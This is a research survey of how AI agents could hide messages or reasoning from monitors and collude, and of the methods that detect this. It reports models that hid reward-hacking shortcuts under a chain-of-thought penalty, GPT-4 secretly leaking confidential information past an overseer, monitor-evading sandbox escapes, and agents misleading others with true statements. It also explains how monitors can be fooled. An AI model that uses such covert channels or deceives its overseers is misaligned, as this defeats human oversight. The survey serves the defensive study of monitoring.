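Pandey and colleagues calculate how much hidden information a monitor could miss by checking only how often a sender uses each message. Suppose a private fact is equally likely to be true or false, and an honest sender uses one message two-thirds of the time and a second message the rest of the time. Even if a monitor confirms that a sender matches these frequencies exactly, each message could reveal anywhere from 0 to 0.459 bits about the fact on average, where 1 bit would reveal it completely. To narrow this range, the monitor would need trusted records of the private fact the sender held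 when it wrote each message.

A monitor that also knows the correct action for each task can work out how much information leaks only if each task fully determines either the message or the rest of the agent's private information. The task fully determines the message when a code reviewer must follow a fixed rule and can answer only "approve" or "reject", but usually not when the reviewer writes a paragraph of comments.

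Pandey and colleagues tested this with real text by attaching programs to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to make its messages leak a private fact. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen leaking case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

The first program changed the frequencies of the messages slightly. A monitor given the method scored 0.645 on single messages. It scored 0.972 on groups of 16 because small traces added up, as they do with "begin" and "start". Monitors that looked for anything unusual scored only 0.49 to 0.50. The second program kept the frequencies almost unchanged. The informed monitor's score fell to 0.540, while the receiver still recovered the fact in 97.7% of rounds. In both cases a separate program hid the message, so the experiment doesn't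 test whether the model could have done it alone.

### Why the proofs don't settle what agents will do

The proofs establish that undetectable methods exist, but not that an agent can carry one out, will find a partner using the same method, or has any reason to try.

Exact knowledge of ordinary text is the hardest condition to judge. A program that runs a language model can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, so text generated by a known model is convenient for hiding a message. An agent that writes a code review doesn't automatically see those probabilities. The monitor may also compare the agent's review with human reviews, or with the same agent's reviews of other code, which follow different probabilities.

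A small error in the sender's estimate can go unnoticed for a long time. If a sender believes that honest writers choose "begin" 75% of the time, when they actually choose it 80% of the time, each choice gives the monitor only 0.010 bits of evidence, compared with 0.278 for the careless sender. By Stein's lemma, the monitor would need about 550 choices, not 20, to reach the same 2% estimate. A sender that stops after a few messages may therefore be safe even if its estimate is slightly wrong.

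The monitor also needs accurate knowledge. If it wrongly assumed that honest writers use "begin" and "start" equally often, it would overlook the careless sender and suspect the honest writers. In practice both sides work from estimates, and the proofs don't show whose will be better.

Rippin (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, concludes that the main barrier to secret communication between the most capable agents is now agreeing on compatible methods and keys without prior contact. A shared file or repeated interaction could help them agree. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that agents with no codebook can learn to communicate covertly by working together repeatedly, so two agents that share no secret at the start of a long project may develop a covert way to communicate during it.

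## Can current language models hide messages, and does training teach them to?

Current language models can hide short messages in ordinary text when someone gives them a method, and training can make them reliable at it. There is little evidence that models in everyday use do it unasked.

If researchers tell a model to hide a message, their experiment can't show whether the model would do so unprompted. If the coder working on the payment page can slip a secret request past a monitor when told to, the company still doesn't know whether the coder would ever try, or whether its training has rewarded it for trying.

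### What GPT-4 could do in 2024

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) set the agenda for research on this subject. In its threat model, a monitor can read every message a group of agents exchanges. The agents may use only encryption that the monitor can undo, so they have to hide secrets in text that looks innocent. Stronger monitors can also inspect an agent's internal state or rewrite messages before they arrive.

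A goal that collusion serves and a penalty for being caught are enough to give agents a reason to hide their messages, even if they have no wish to deceive. Suppose two agents earn 10 points for honest work and 14 for collusion, but lose 8 if a monitor catches them colluding. If they collude openly and the monitor catches them, they end up with 6, which is worse than honest work. If they collude through hidden messages that the monitor notices with probability p, they can expect 14 − 8p, which is better than honest work when p is below 50%. Without a monitor, open collusion also earns 14, so the agents gain nothing by hiding it.

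Motwani and colleagues built a set of tests called CASE and ran it on six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Some of the tests measured individual skills needed for secret communication, such as settling on a method without talking, by guessing what the other agent would choose. GPT-4 matched a copy of itself about 56% of the time on a simple method, but only about 16% of the time on a complex one. It couldn't encrypt text with a shared key unless it had a tool for running code.

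Another test combined the skills by requiring a sender to get a message past an overseer to a receiver. GPT-4 succeeded about 26% of the time. Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 was a large improvement on the earlier models, and that progress might favour colluding agents even over an equally capable overseer.

They still judged that the models of the time could not hide messages using advanced methods, and that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk. They recommended repeating the tests on each new generation because the improvement had come so suddenly.

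### Short messages between 2026 models

In 2025 Zolkowski and colleagues reported in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* that leading models could pass hidden messages. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, measured how often this works in three newer models, all smaller versions that their developers sell cheaply. Each model received an everyday request, a short private message and a rule for hiding the message in its answer. The same model then received the answer and the rule, and tried to recover the message. The table shows how many messages out of 400 got through under two of the six rules.

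| Model | Easier rule | Harder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 395 (99%) | 380 (95%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 316 (79%) | 288 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 243 (61%) | 35 (9%) |

GPT-5.4-mini scored low under the harder rule because in 337 of the 400 cases it wrote an answer too short to hold the message.

All but one of these rates are much higher than GPT-4's 26%, but the two tests are not comparable because GPT-4 had to get past an overseer, while Tailor and colleagues counted only whether the message arrived. Some of the answers contained openly coded strings that any monitor would notice.

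A message can also fail to get through because the receiving model misses it. Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that looked for the private message in all 7,200 answers, and it found 168 cases where this had happened. In 706 answers the message took a form that the rule had not specified, and 675 of these came from Gemini. A monitor that knew the rule but checked only for the obvious form would have missed them.

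How many messages were recovered depended heavily on the receiver's model. Given the same 158 answers, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. So a company that uses a different model for its reviewer may make secret messages harder to read, as well as making shared mistakes less likely. But this protection mostly disappears if the receiver learns what to look for. In a further test with 72 of Gemini's answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 5 messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained how to extract them.

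Even Gemini didn't read hidden messages very exactly. The researchers edited 58 answers so that the hidden message differed by one character, and Gemini returned the old message in 44 cases and the new one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It was evidently reading something, but it probably filled in the likeliest word, as a person does with a misspelling. That works for plain words but not for passwords, where every character counts, or for encrypted text, which looks random. The strongest proofs of undetectable hiding generally rely on the sender encrypting the message first. High success rates with readable messages are therefore weak evidence that a model could use those methods without help from a program.

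### Can a model reason in secret?

An agent hiding a message already has the content, but to plan in secret it would have to work through a problem inside text that seems to be about something else. This matters for collusion because an agent's chain of thought is one of the best places to catch a plan, as long as the agent has to plan there in the open.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared models' ability to hide messages with their ability to hide reasoning. They had models answer an ordinary question while hiding a list of values in the answer. The prompt supplied the values in the message condition, while in the reasoning condition the model had to calculate each value from the one before it. A second model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious the answers looked.

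Schulz and colleagues tested eight leading models. Given only a description and two worked examples, several could hide supplied values accurately without looking suspicious. Almost none could do the same while reasoning. They got the first few values right and then did no better than guessing. Schulz and colleagues think the models had worked out those first values internally and then written them down, so they were again only hiding values they already had.

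They then trained six models on finished examples to find out whether the models were unable to learn the skill or just had trouble discovering it on their own. The table shows how many training steps five of the models needed to hide 95% of the values correctly in one version of the task.

| Model | Supplied values | Calculated values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
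| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not reached after 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not reached after 21,000 |

The sixth and largest model, Inkling, learned to hide supplied values in 1,000 steps but had not learned the harder skill when its training stopped at 2,000 steps.

The exception was a packing puzzle, in which the model tries out several solutions and it hardly matters which ones. These arbitrary choices can carry information without affecting the answer. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that could reason in secret on this puzzle without training. It got 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% when it had to answer at once and 50% expected from guessing. Agents make many similar choices in their ordinary work, such as what to name a variable, and Schulz and colleagues advise monitors to pay particular attention to them.

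A model could in principle calculate everything internally and write the hidden text without relying on it. To check this, the researchers changed one hidden value partway through and let the model continue. Beyond the first three or four values, no successfully trained model returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, as expected if they were using the hidden text to think.

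The results are encouraging for anyone who relies on reading chains of thought, but Schulz and colleagues trained only smaller models and tested the most capable ones only by prompting. In each setting where some models showed hidden reasoning and others didn't, the more capable model was the one that showed it. They also had to leave Claude out of most of the prompting tests because Claude models often refused the task.

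### Do models hide messages unasked?

Motwani and colleagues came closest to observing unprompted hiding in a simulated case of insider trading. GPT-4 had confidential information about companies, instructions not to share it, and a warning that an overseer was reading its answers. It refused to give a user advice based on that information. But when the researchers supplied background knowledge that GPT-4 and the user shared and the overseer apparently lacked, GPT-4 used it to pass the information on secretly, against its instructions. The case shows that a model may break a rule when its overseer seems unable to detect it. However, it is weak evidence about what two agents would do by themselves, because the researchers supplied the background knowledge and the recipient was a human user.

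Nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model, according to Schulz and colleagues. They suggest that training may put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, that models may lack sufficient control over what they write in it, or that the skill may be hard to learn. The second explanation fits Gemini 3.1 Pro less well. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that it scores higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

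Developers have begun to look for hidden codes in their own models. Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, reports that Anthropic found no evidence of systematic steganographic reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6, though the model could do some computation outside its visible reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic looked for a code in the model's work on competition mathematics, where it had nothing to hide. A model might still use a code there to save effort. The objection seems right, so the test can't rule out that the model would use a code when it did have something to hide.

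Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues more broadly that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It lists as limitations of this argument that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly with scale. GPT-4's jump in 2024 is a reason to take the possibility of sudden change seriously.

### Training against a monitor

Training can teach a model to hide messages if the reward depends on conveying information and a monitor penalises whatever it notices. Mathew and colleagues (2024), cited by Schulz and colleagues, showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that hidden messaging can emerge when a model is trained against a monitor by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

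Schulz and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a method for hiding values in text and reduced its reward when the text looked suspicious. Within about 100 training steps, the model learned to pass on values it was given almost perfectly. Its hidden reasoning reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

The packing puzzle was again much easier, and one version of it comes closer than the others to showing hidden reasoning arising by accident. The researchers described the hiding method but rewarded only the correct final answer. The small Qwen model learned nothing. A much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was getting every answer right by step 30 and had started using the hiding method, although the reward never depended on it. A developer who rewards only results could therefore reinforce hidden reasoning without meaning to, at least if the model already knows a method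 that helps. No one has yet shown that a model would invent a comparable method in ordinary training.

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, found that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought could catch cheating on coding tasks far better than one that saw only its actions. Developers are therefore tempted to apply this kind of pressure by lowering the model's reward when the monitor flags cheating. With light training, this produced more capable and better-aligned agents. But it can also teach a model to hide whatever the monitor penalises, and the model may keep cheating.

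### Google's accidental penalty

In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, describes the run as small and "not part of any production model".

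Over the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts. About 11 of the first 100 would be silent and 89 open. By the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled while open ones fell by a tenth, so the penalty affected the model's writing far more than its behavior.

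The model might have stopped mentioning shortcuts for another reason, such as having become used to them. Google therefore looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Google's model concealed its shortcuts by not mentioning them. This isn't steganography, because no key or method could recover the missing information from the text. The model also had no partner to communicate with. A monitor could still catch the shortcuts by examining the finished work, which is harder when two agents use a hidden message to arrange something that hasn't happened yet.

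The accident is still relevant to hidden messages because it shows this pressure arising in a real company's training. In Google's run, the model could avoid the penalty by staying silent. Agents that must coordinate have to communicate, so a similar penalty on their messages would give them more reason to disguise what they say. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

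### Hidden messages or unwatched channels?

One argument that the danger is near is that models' ability to hide messages has grown quickly. In 2024 GPT-4 got a message past an overseer in about a quarter of attempts. By 2026 a cheap model could read nearly all of its own hidden messages under some rules, and a mid-sized one could learn to hide values from a monitor in about 100 steps. Rippin also found that tools make undetectable methods available to agents, since a program can do the exact calculations that models do badly.

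But the agents that cooperated without permission in July 2026 wrote in readable English on a package server. Agents that use an unwatched channel avoid nearly every difficulty seen in the experiments. They don't need a shared method, any model can be the receiver, and a long technical message arrives complete. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported another unintended route: two agents the company had separated exchanged information through the hardware they shared.

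Unwatched channels look like the more pressing problem for now. Agents have already used them to cause harm, while hidden messages have so far appeared mainly where researchers supplied a method or a reward for secrecy. This could change as companies improve their monitoring, because agents gain from hiding messages only once someone monitors them and penalises what the messages reveal.

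## How can hidden messages be detected?

A monitor can look for hidden messages in three ways. It can test whether a text is unusual for its writer, reword the text to see whether the receiver does worse, or check whether the text helps the receiver more than it helps another reader. No method catches every hidden message, and each needs a different kind of access.

| Method | What it measures | What the monitor needs | When it fails |
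|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | How unusual the text is for an honest writer | Accurate probabilities for normal text | The sender matches normal text, or the monitor is wrong about what is normal |
| Paraphrase test | How much the receiver loses when the wording changes | A way to reword messages and try both versions on the receiver | The secret lies in the meaning, or the rewording damages the meaning |
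| Usefulness test | How much more the message helps the receiver than another reader | The receiver, a comparable reader and a task with known answers | The secret doesn't affect that task, or the receiver underperforms on purpose |

### Comparing a text with normal text

Testing whether a text carries a hidden message is called steganalysis, and its standard statistical tool is the likelihood-ratio test. The monitor works out how probable the text x would be from a sender with a secret, P_S(x), and from an honest writer, P_C(x). It flags the text if

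log₂(P_S(x)/P_C(x)) > t

where the threshold t sets the rate of false alarms. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more hidden messages.

In the earlier example, honest writers chose "start" over "begin" 20% of the time, and a careless sender chose it half the time. Each "start" therefore adds log₂(0.5/0.2) = 1.32 bits of evidence of a hidden message, and each "begin" subtracts 0.68 bits. A text with 8 uses of "start" in 20 choices scores about 2.4 bits, which means the careless sender is about five times as likely as an honest writer to produce it.

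The test's accuracy depends on how well the monitor models normal text. In that example, flagging texts with at least 8 uses of "start" wrongly flagged only 3% of the honest writers, but the same rule would flag 58% of texts by an honest writer who uses the word 40% of the time.

A company that runs the sender's model can directly read the probability the model assigned to each word. This is less helpful if the sender has had extra training for its job. As *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) points out, such training changes a model's text whether or not the text contains a hidden message, so a difference from the original model is weak evidence of one.

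Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that building a model of normal reasoning for chains of thought is circular, because the monitor would need examples it knows to be honest and has no independent way of finding them. Normal reasoning also varies so much between AI models that examples from one may not suit another.

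### One detector and two hiding methods

A monitor seldom knows P_S(x) either, because that would require knowing how the sender hides its messages. Practical detectors therefore learn from examples. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) trained a detector on answers from two small open models, some with hidden messages and some without. The detector combined 17 measurements, most of which captured how probable the text was under two other models.

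The test used 104 answers and several hiding methods, and covered topics that were not in the detector's training data. One method hid data in nearly every word, at about one bit per token (a word or part of a word). Another replaced a few words with synonyms and hid only one to four bits per answer.

| | Method using nearly every word | Method using a few synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.73 |
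| Messages caught at a strict threshold | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The strict threshold produced one false alarm in 104 honest answers, but at this threshold the detector was almost useless against the synonym method, despite an AUROC of 0.73. A more sensitive threshold caught many more of these messages but also flagged 35 of the 104 honest answers.

This difference fits the theory, since a longer hidden message usually leaves more evidence. But a colluding agent may not need a long message. The coder working on the payment page could use a single bit to tell the reviewer to approve bad code.

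A language model can also read messages and look for anything suspicious. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports that even strong Claude models could not pick out the conversations with hidden messages until they had seen a few examples of the method. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many exchanges in which agents found willing partners.

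### Rewording the message

The paraphrase test changes the wording of a message but keeps its meaning. If the receiver then does worse, it was probably using something other than the plain meaning.

Suppose a company suspects that the coder's notes contain hidden messages to the reviewer about which code is faulty. The company shows the reviewer pairs of code changes, with one faulty change in each pair, and asks which one is faulty. It repeats the test with reworded notes, and with a similar model that has never worked with the coder. The numbers in this table are invented.

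| Faulty changes identified | No notes | Original notes | Reworded notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reviewer | 50% | 90% | 65% |
| Newcomer | 50% | 66% | 64% |

Rewording lowers the usual reviewer's score by 25 percentage points but the newcomer's by only 2. If rewording had damaged the meaning, the newcomer should have done much worse too. Most of the usual reviewer's drop therefore probably comes from losing a signal in the wording that the newcomer couldn't use.

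Anthropic used a more elaborate version of the test to look for hidden reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, another model rewords chains of thought that led the tested model to correct answers. The developer then trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered chains of thought and another on the reworded ones. If both copies perform equally well, the tested model's ability apparently didn't depend on a code in the wording.

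This conclusion assumes that rewording would have removed any code. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality, and to make loan decisions from those summaries. In this artificial task, nationality determined the right decision, while financial details alone gave the right answer only about 70% of the time. The researchers hid the nationality in six ways and tried two rewriters, a mild one that followed instructions adapted from Anthropic's work and a harsh one that was told to disrupt every possible code. The table shows how often the model still made the right decision.

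| Where the secret was | Original | Mild rewriter | Harsh rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, method 1 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, method 2 | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, method 1 | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, method 2 | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, method 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, method 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild rewriter fully removed only one of the six codes. Neither rewriter removed the codes based on meaning, such as describing the same job history favourably for one nationality and unfavourably for the other. Rewriting such a summary without changing its meaning leaves the secret in place.

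The harsh rewriter also distorted the content of 16% of the summaries, according to an AI judge, compared with 3% for the mild one. In one case it relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure, which made them twelve times as high. Such a change could make a receiver do worse even if the original summary contained no hidden message.

The paraphrase test can mislead in both directions. Performance may stay the same because the code survived the rewriting, or drop because the rewriter lost useful facts. Anwar and colleagues planted their codes deliberately, so codes that arise by accident in training might be easier to disrupt.

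A rewriter removes hidden messages better if it knows what to look for. The messages in *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) depend on what kind of reasoning step a model takes, not on how it phrases the step, so they mostly survived ordinary rewording. When the researchers told the rewriter to remove the kind of step that carried the message, the share of messages that arrived correctly fell by 58 to 72 percentage points. But a monitor that knew which kind of step to remove would already have made good progress in finding the code.

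Models can also learn codes that survive rewording. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) cites an experiment from Mathew, Matthews and colleagues' *Hidden in Plain Text*, in which two models learned to pass secret messages even though a rewriter reworded their text during training. The roadmap therefore suggests adding the rewriter only when the model is in use. If performance doesn't drop, this is some evidence that the model isn't relying on a code, because it had no chance to adapt to the rewriter during training.

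### Does the message help its receiver more than another reader?

Anwar and colleagues define a message as steganographic if it is more useful to its receiver than to a comparable reader, called the sentinel, who doesn't know the code. Usefulness is how much the message improves the reader's performance on a chosen task with known answers. This definition doesn't require knowing what normal text looks like.

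Let U_rec(task) be the best average score the receiver can achieve without the message, and U_rec(task, message) the best it can achieve with it. The message's usefulness to the receiver is

I_rec = U_rec(task, message) − U_rec(task)

I_sen is the same quantity for the sentinel. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

and dividing it by I_rec gives the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can access. With the invented numbers above, the original notes improve the usual reviewer's score by 40 points and the newcomer's by 16. The gap is 24 points, and 24/40 is 0.6, so 60% of the notes' value to the reviewer is unavailable to the newcomer.

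This test can catch a hidden message even when the text carrying it matches normal text perfectly, because the theorems on undetectable hiding cover only the text, not what the receiver does with it.

In the loan experiment, the gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 points, so it revealed even the two that had survived both rewriters. The largest gap was inflated because the summaries were in a style unfamiliar to the sentinel, which did no better than guessing. When the sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduced the gap from 52 points to about 35.

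A second experiment used models that had learned code words for the results of coin flips. For the model with the most code words, a sentinel that knew none of them missed 92% of the reasoning's usefulness, while one that knew some missed only 29%. Giving a sentinel more time to think also reduced the share it missed, as it began to work out what the code words meant.

The definition excludes some behaviour that a company might still want to know about. In another version of the loan task, a model learned to signal the right decision through a positive or negative tone. An ordinary model could read the tone as well as the model's partner could, so there was no positive gap.

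Whether a test detects a hidden message depends heavily on the task it uses. In one test, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve a maths problem, and large when the task was to tell whether the writer suspected it was being tested. A company that checks only whether notes help with faulty code would miss a secret about customer data. Anwar and colleagues recommend using a range of tasks based on specific threats.

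A gap can also appear because the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. Using several sentinels helps rule this out, since a gap that persists against highly capable ones is harder to explain by ability. The test can also miss a hidden message if the receiver deliberately does badly to conceal what it has learned, or if it acts on the message only weeks later, after the test has ended.

### Detection across several companies

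The usefulness test requires the company to run the receiver repeatedly under controlled conditions, which it usually can't do with another company's agent. Ghanem (2026) designs a detector for this situation in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. Agents acting for different people or companies share a system, such as a marketplace where suppliers' agents bid for contracts. The monitor sees some or all of their messages, tool calls and timing, but can't inspect the models or their private instructions.

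The detector combines five signals:

- Mutual information, a measure of how well one thing predicts another, between what an agent writes and the outcome across repeated runs. For example, an agent's choice of opening remark might predict which supplier wins.
- A shuffling test, which checks whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger than it would be if the monitor swapped the agents' identities at random.
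- Differences between the agents' word choices and normal text for the same situation.
- Patterns in when and how often agents act.
- Patterns in the order and content of their tool calls.

A sender who hides one kind of trace could still leave another, so combining the signals should make evasion harder. For the first signal, Ghanem assumes that mutual information is close to zero among honest agents. This seems doubtful in an auction, where an honest low bid also predicts the winner.

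To limit false alarms, the monitor scores runs known to contain no collusion and uses those scores to set its alarm threshold. With 1,000 such runs and a limit of 1%, it sets the threshold so that only 10 of them would raise an alarm. The false alarm rate then stays within the limit on average if later honest runs resemble these. If the agents start selling a new product or switch to a new model, the company would need to check the threshold again.

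Ghanem proposes comparing the detector with alternatives including a language model that reads the transcripts, an earlier detector based on mutual information, the regret measure from COLOSSEUM, and a search for unusual patterns in who interacts with whom. A probe that reads the models' internal activity would show how much the detector loses by not having access to it.

Ghanem has not yet measured the detector's detection or false-alarm rates, and labels all the numbers in the paper's results tables "illustrative placeholders" to be replaced after the experiments. They show what Ghanem expects to find, so they are not evidence that the detector works.

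### Senders that adapt

Ghanem mainly proposes testing the detector against agents that keep changing how they communicate. In each round, the agents look for a variation that lowers the detector's score while still conveying a minimum amount of information. They know how the detector works but not which honest runs were used to set its threshold. The test would produce a curve showing how detection changes over up to eight rounds, which is more informative than a single score against a fixed code.

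Cachin's limit on every possible test applies here too, and Ghanem puts it in a simpler, looser form. If the false-alarm rate is α and the relative entropy is ε, the share of collusion that the monitor catches is at most

α + √(ε/2)

Here ε uses natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 1.44 bits. If α is 1% and ε is 0.02, no monitor can catch more than 11% of cases. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and the messages are independent, the limit falls to 6%. Agents can lower ε by communicating less, and access to tools gives them more places to hide messages.

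A monitor that checks each session separately may also miss a message spread over several sessions. Ghanem suggests keeping a record for each agent and adding up weak evidence across sessions. This requires agents to have stable identities, which a shared marketplace could make a condition of use.

Dimgba and Williams ran a small test of how a sender adapts to detection. They rewrote the answers that their detector flagged and let the sender react over four rounds, using 48 answers. In the last round, a sender that never changed its method got 6 complete messages through, while one that could switch methods after a failure got 12 through, mostly by moving from the method that the detector caught easily to the synonym method. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

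When Dimgba and Williams rewrote all 104 answers containing messages hidden in the choice of synonyms, only one message survived intact. When they rewrote only the answers that the detector flagged at the strict threshold, 103 survived, because the detector missed nearly all the answers containing messages.

### Can a model reliably monitor a more capable one?

Language-model monitors often have to watch agents more capable than themselves. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the overseen system was 400 Elo points stronger. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage has an expected score of about 91%.

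In recent tests of leading models, reported in AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning on hard problems. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

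AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without its usual safeguards, escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

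A monitor's performance depends on more than its capability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on a task where a 20-line program could achieve the best possible score. The models scored 30 to 49 percentage points below that, and the more capable ones did not do noticeably better, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. The models scored almost 100% once the researchers told them what to compare.

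A less capable monitor can therefore be reliable when people know what it should check. In the software company, a small model could confirm that the reviewer ran every required test before approving the payment page, however capable the reviewer was. It would find it much harder to tell whether a friendly remark in the coder's notes was also a signal, because a more capable coder could choose a signal that nobody had told the monitor to look for.

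## How can collusion be detected without decoding any message?

Investigators can look for collusion in what agents do, or in the activity inside their models, without finding or reading a secret message. Tests on past cartels and in simulations show that both methods can separate colluders from honest agents. But honest agents sometimes produce the same signs, and if collusion is rare, most alarms will be false.

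### Collusion through true statements

Some collusion involves no hidden message. Suppose the coder working on the payment page tells the planner that the page passed all 40 tests, and the reviewer adds that the coder's last three pages had no faults. Both statements are true, but the two agents have agreed not to mention that none of the tests covers refunds. A search for hidden text would find nothing in these messages, and rewording them wouldn't help because their plain meaning would still mislead the planner.

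Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tested this kind of collusion on a simulated social network based on real rumours. A team of agents that could post only true statements, and only in public, tried to lead other agents to a false conclusion about how events were connected. Across 14 model families, the success rate reached 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.6% for open-weight ones. Reasoning models were easier to mislead, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a tendency to fit unrelated facts into one story. The misled agents then repeated the false conclusion in good faith, and the agents that judged their reports accepted that conclusion more than 60% of the time.

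*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites this study as evidence that detectors built for steganography are useless against such collusion, though it mistakenly credits the 74.4% figure to Motwani and colleagues. The study's researchers designed the colluding team, so the study shows that the approach works but doesn't show that agents would adopt it unasked.

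### Choices that match too closely

If agents are colluding, their actions may depend on each other more than their task explains. Suppose later tests show that the reviewer approved 30% of one coder's faulty changes but only 5% of the other's. If the faults were equally hard to spot, the company should find out what connects the reviewer to the first coder. The regret measure that Nakamura and colleagues use also relies on outcomes, so nobody has to read the agents' messages.

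*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) describes a more formal test that economists use for auctions. The investigator predicts each firm's bid from its costs, then subtracts the prediction from the actual bid. The difference, called the residual, is the part of the bid that costs don't explain. If firms bid independently, one firm's residuals should not help predict another's. The table shows invented residuals for two suppliers, in thousands of dollars.

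| Contract | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +2 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | +4 | +5 |
| 4 | −5 | −4 |

Each supplier's residuals average zero, so their correlation is

Σ(eₐ·e_b) / √(Σeₐ² · Σe_b²) = 52/54 ≈ 0.96

where eₐ and e_b are the two suppliers' residuals on the same contract. Whenever A bids more than its costs suggest, so does B. Four contracts are too few to prove much, but the same pattern over 100 contracts would be hard to put down to luck.

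*Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) applied this test to real bids by 14 pairs of firms that often competed for the same contracts. The test rejected independence at the 5% level except for two bidders, D and T. When nearly every pair fails, either collusion is widespread or the predictions leave out something that affects all the firms, such as higher material prices.

### Price screens

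Competition authorities also use simpler tests, called screens, which look for suspicious patterns in the bids and don't require cost data. When firms rig a tender, they decide in advance who will win, and the others deliberately bid higher. These losing bids don't depend only on each firm's own costs, so they tend to bunch together above the winning bid.

*Collusion Detection with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) defines several common screens. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. The spread is the relative difference between the highest and lowest bids. The relative distance is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. The table applies these screens to two invented tenders.

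| Screen | Competitive bids: 100, 108, 115, 125 | Rigged bids: 118, 124, 125, 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Spread | 25% | 7.6% |
| Relative distance | 0.9 | 3.9 |

Real cartels show a similar pattern. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) reports that rigging roughly halved both the coefficient of variation and the spread of bids in Swiss cases, and cut the coefficient of variation to about a third in Italian and Japanese cases.

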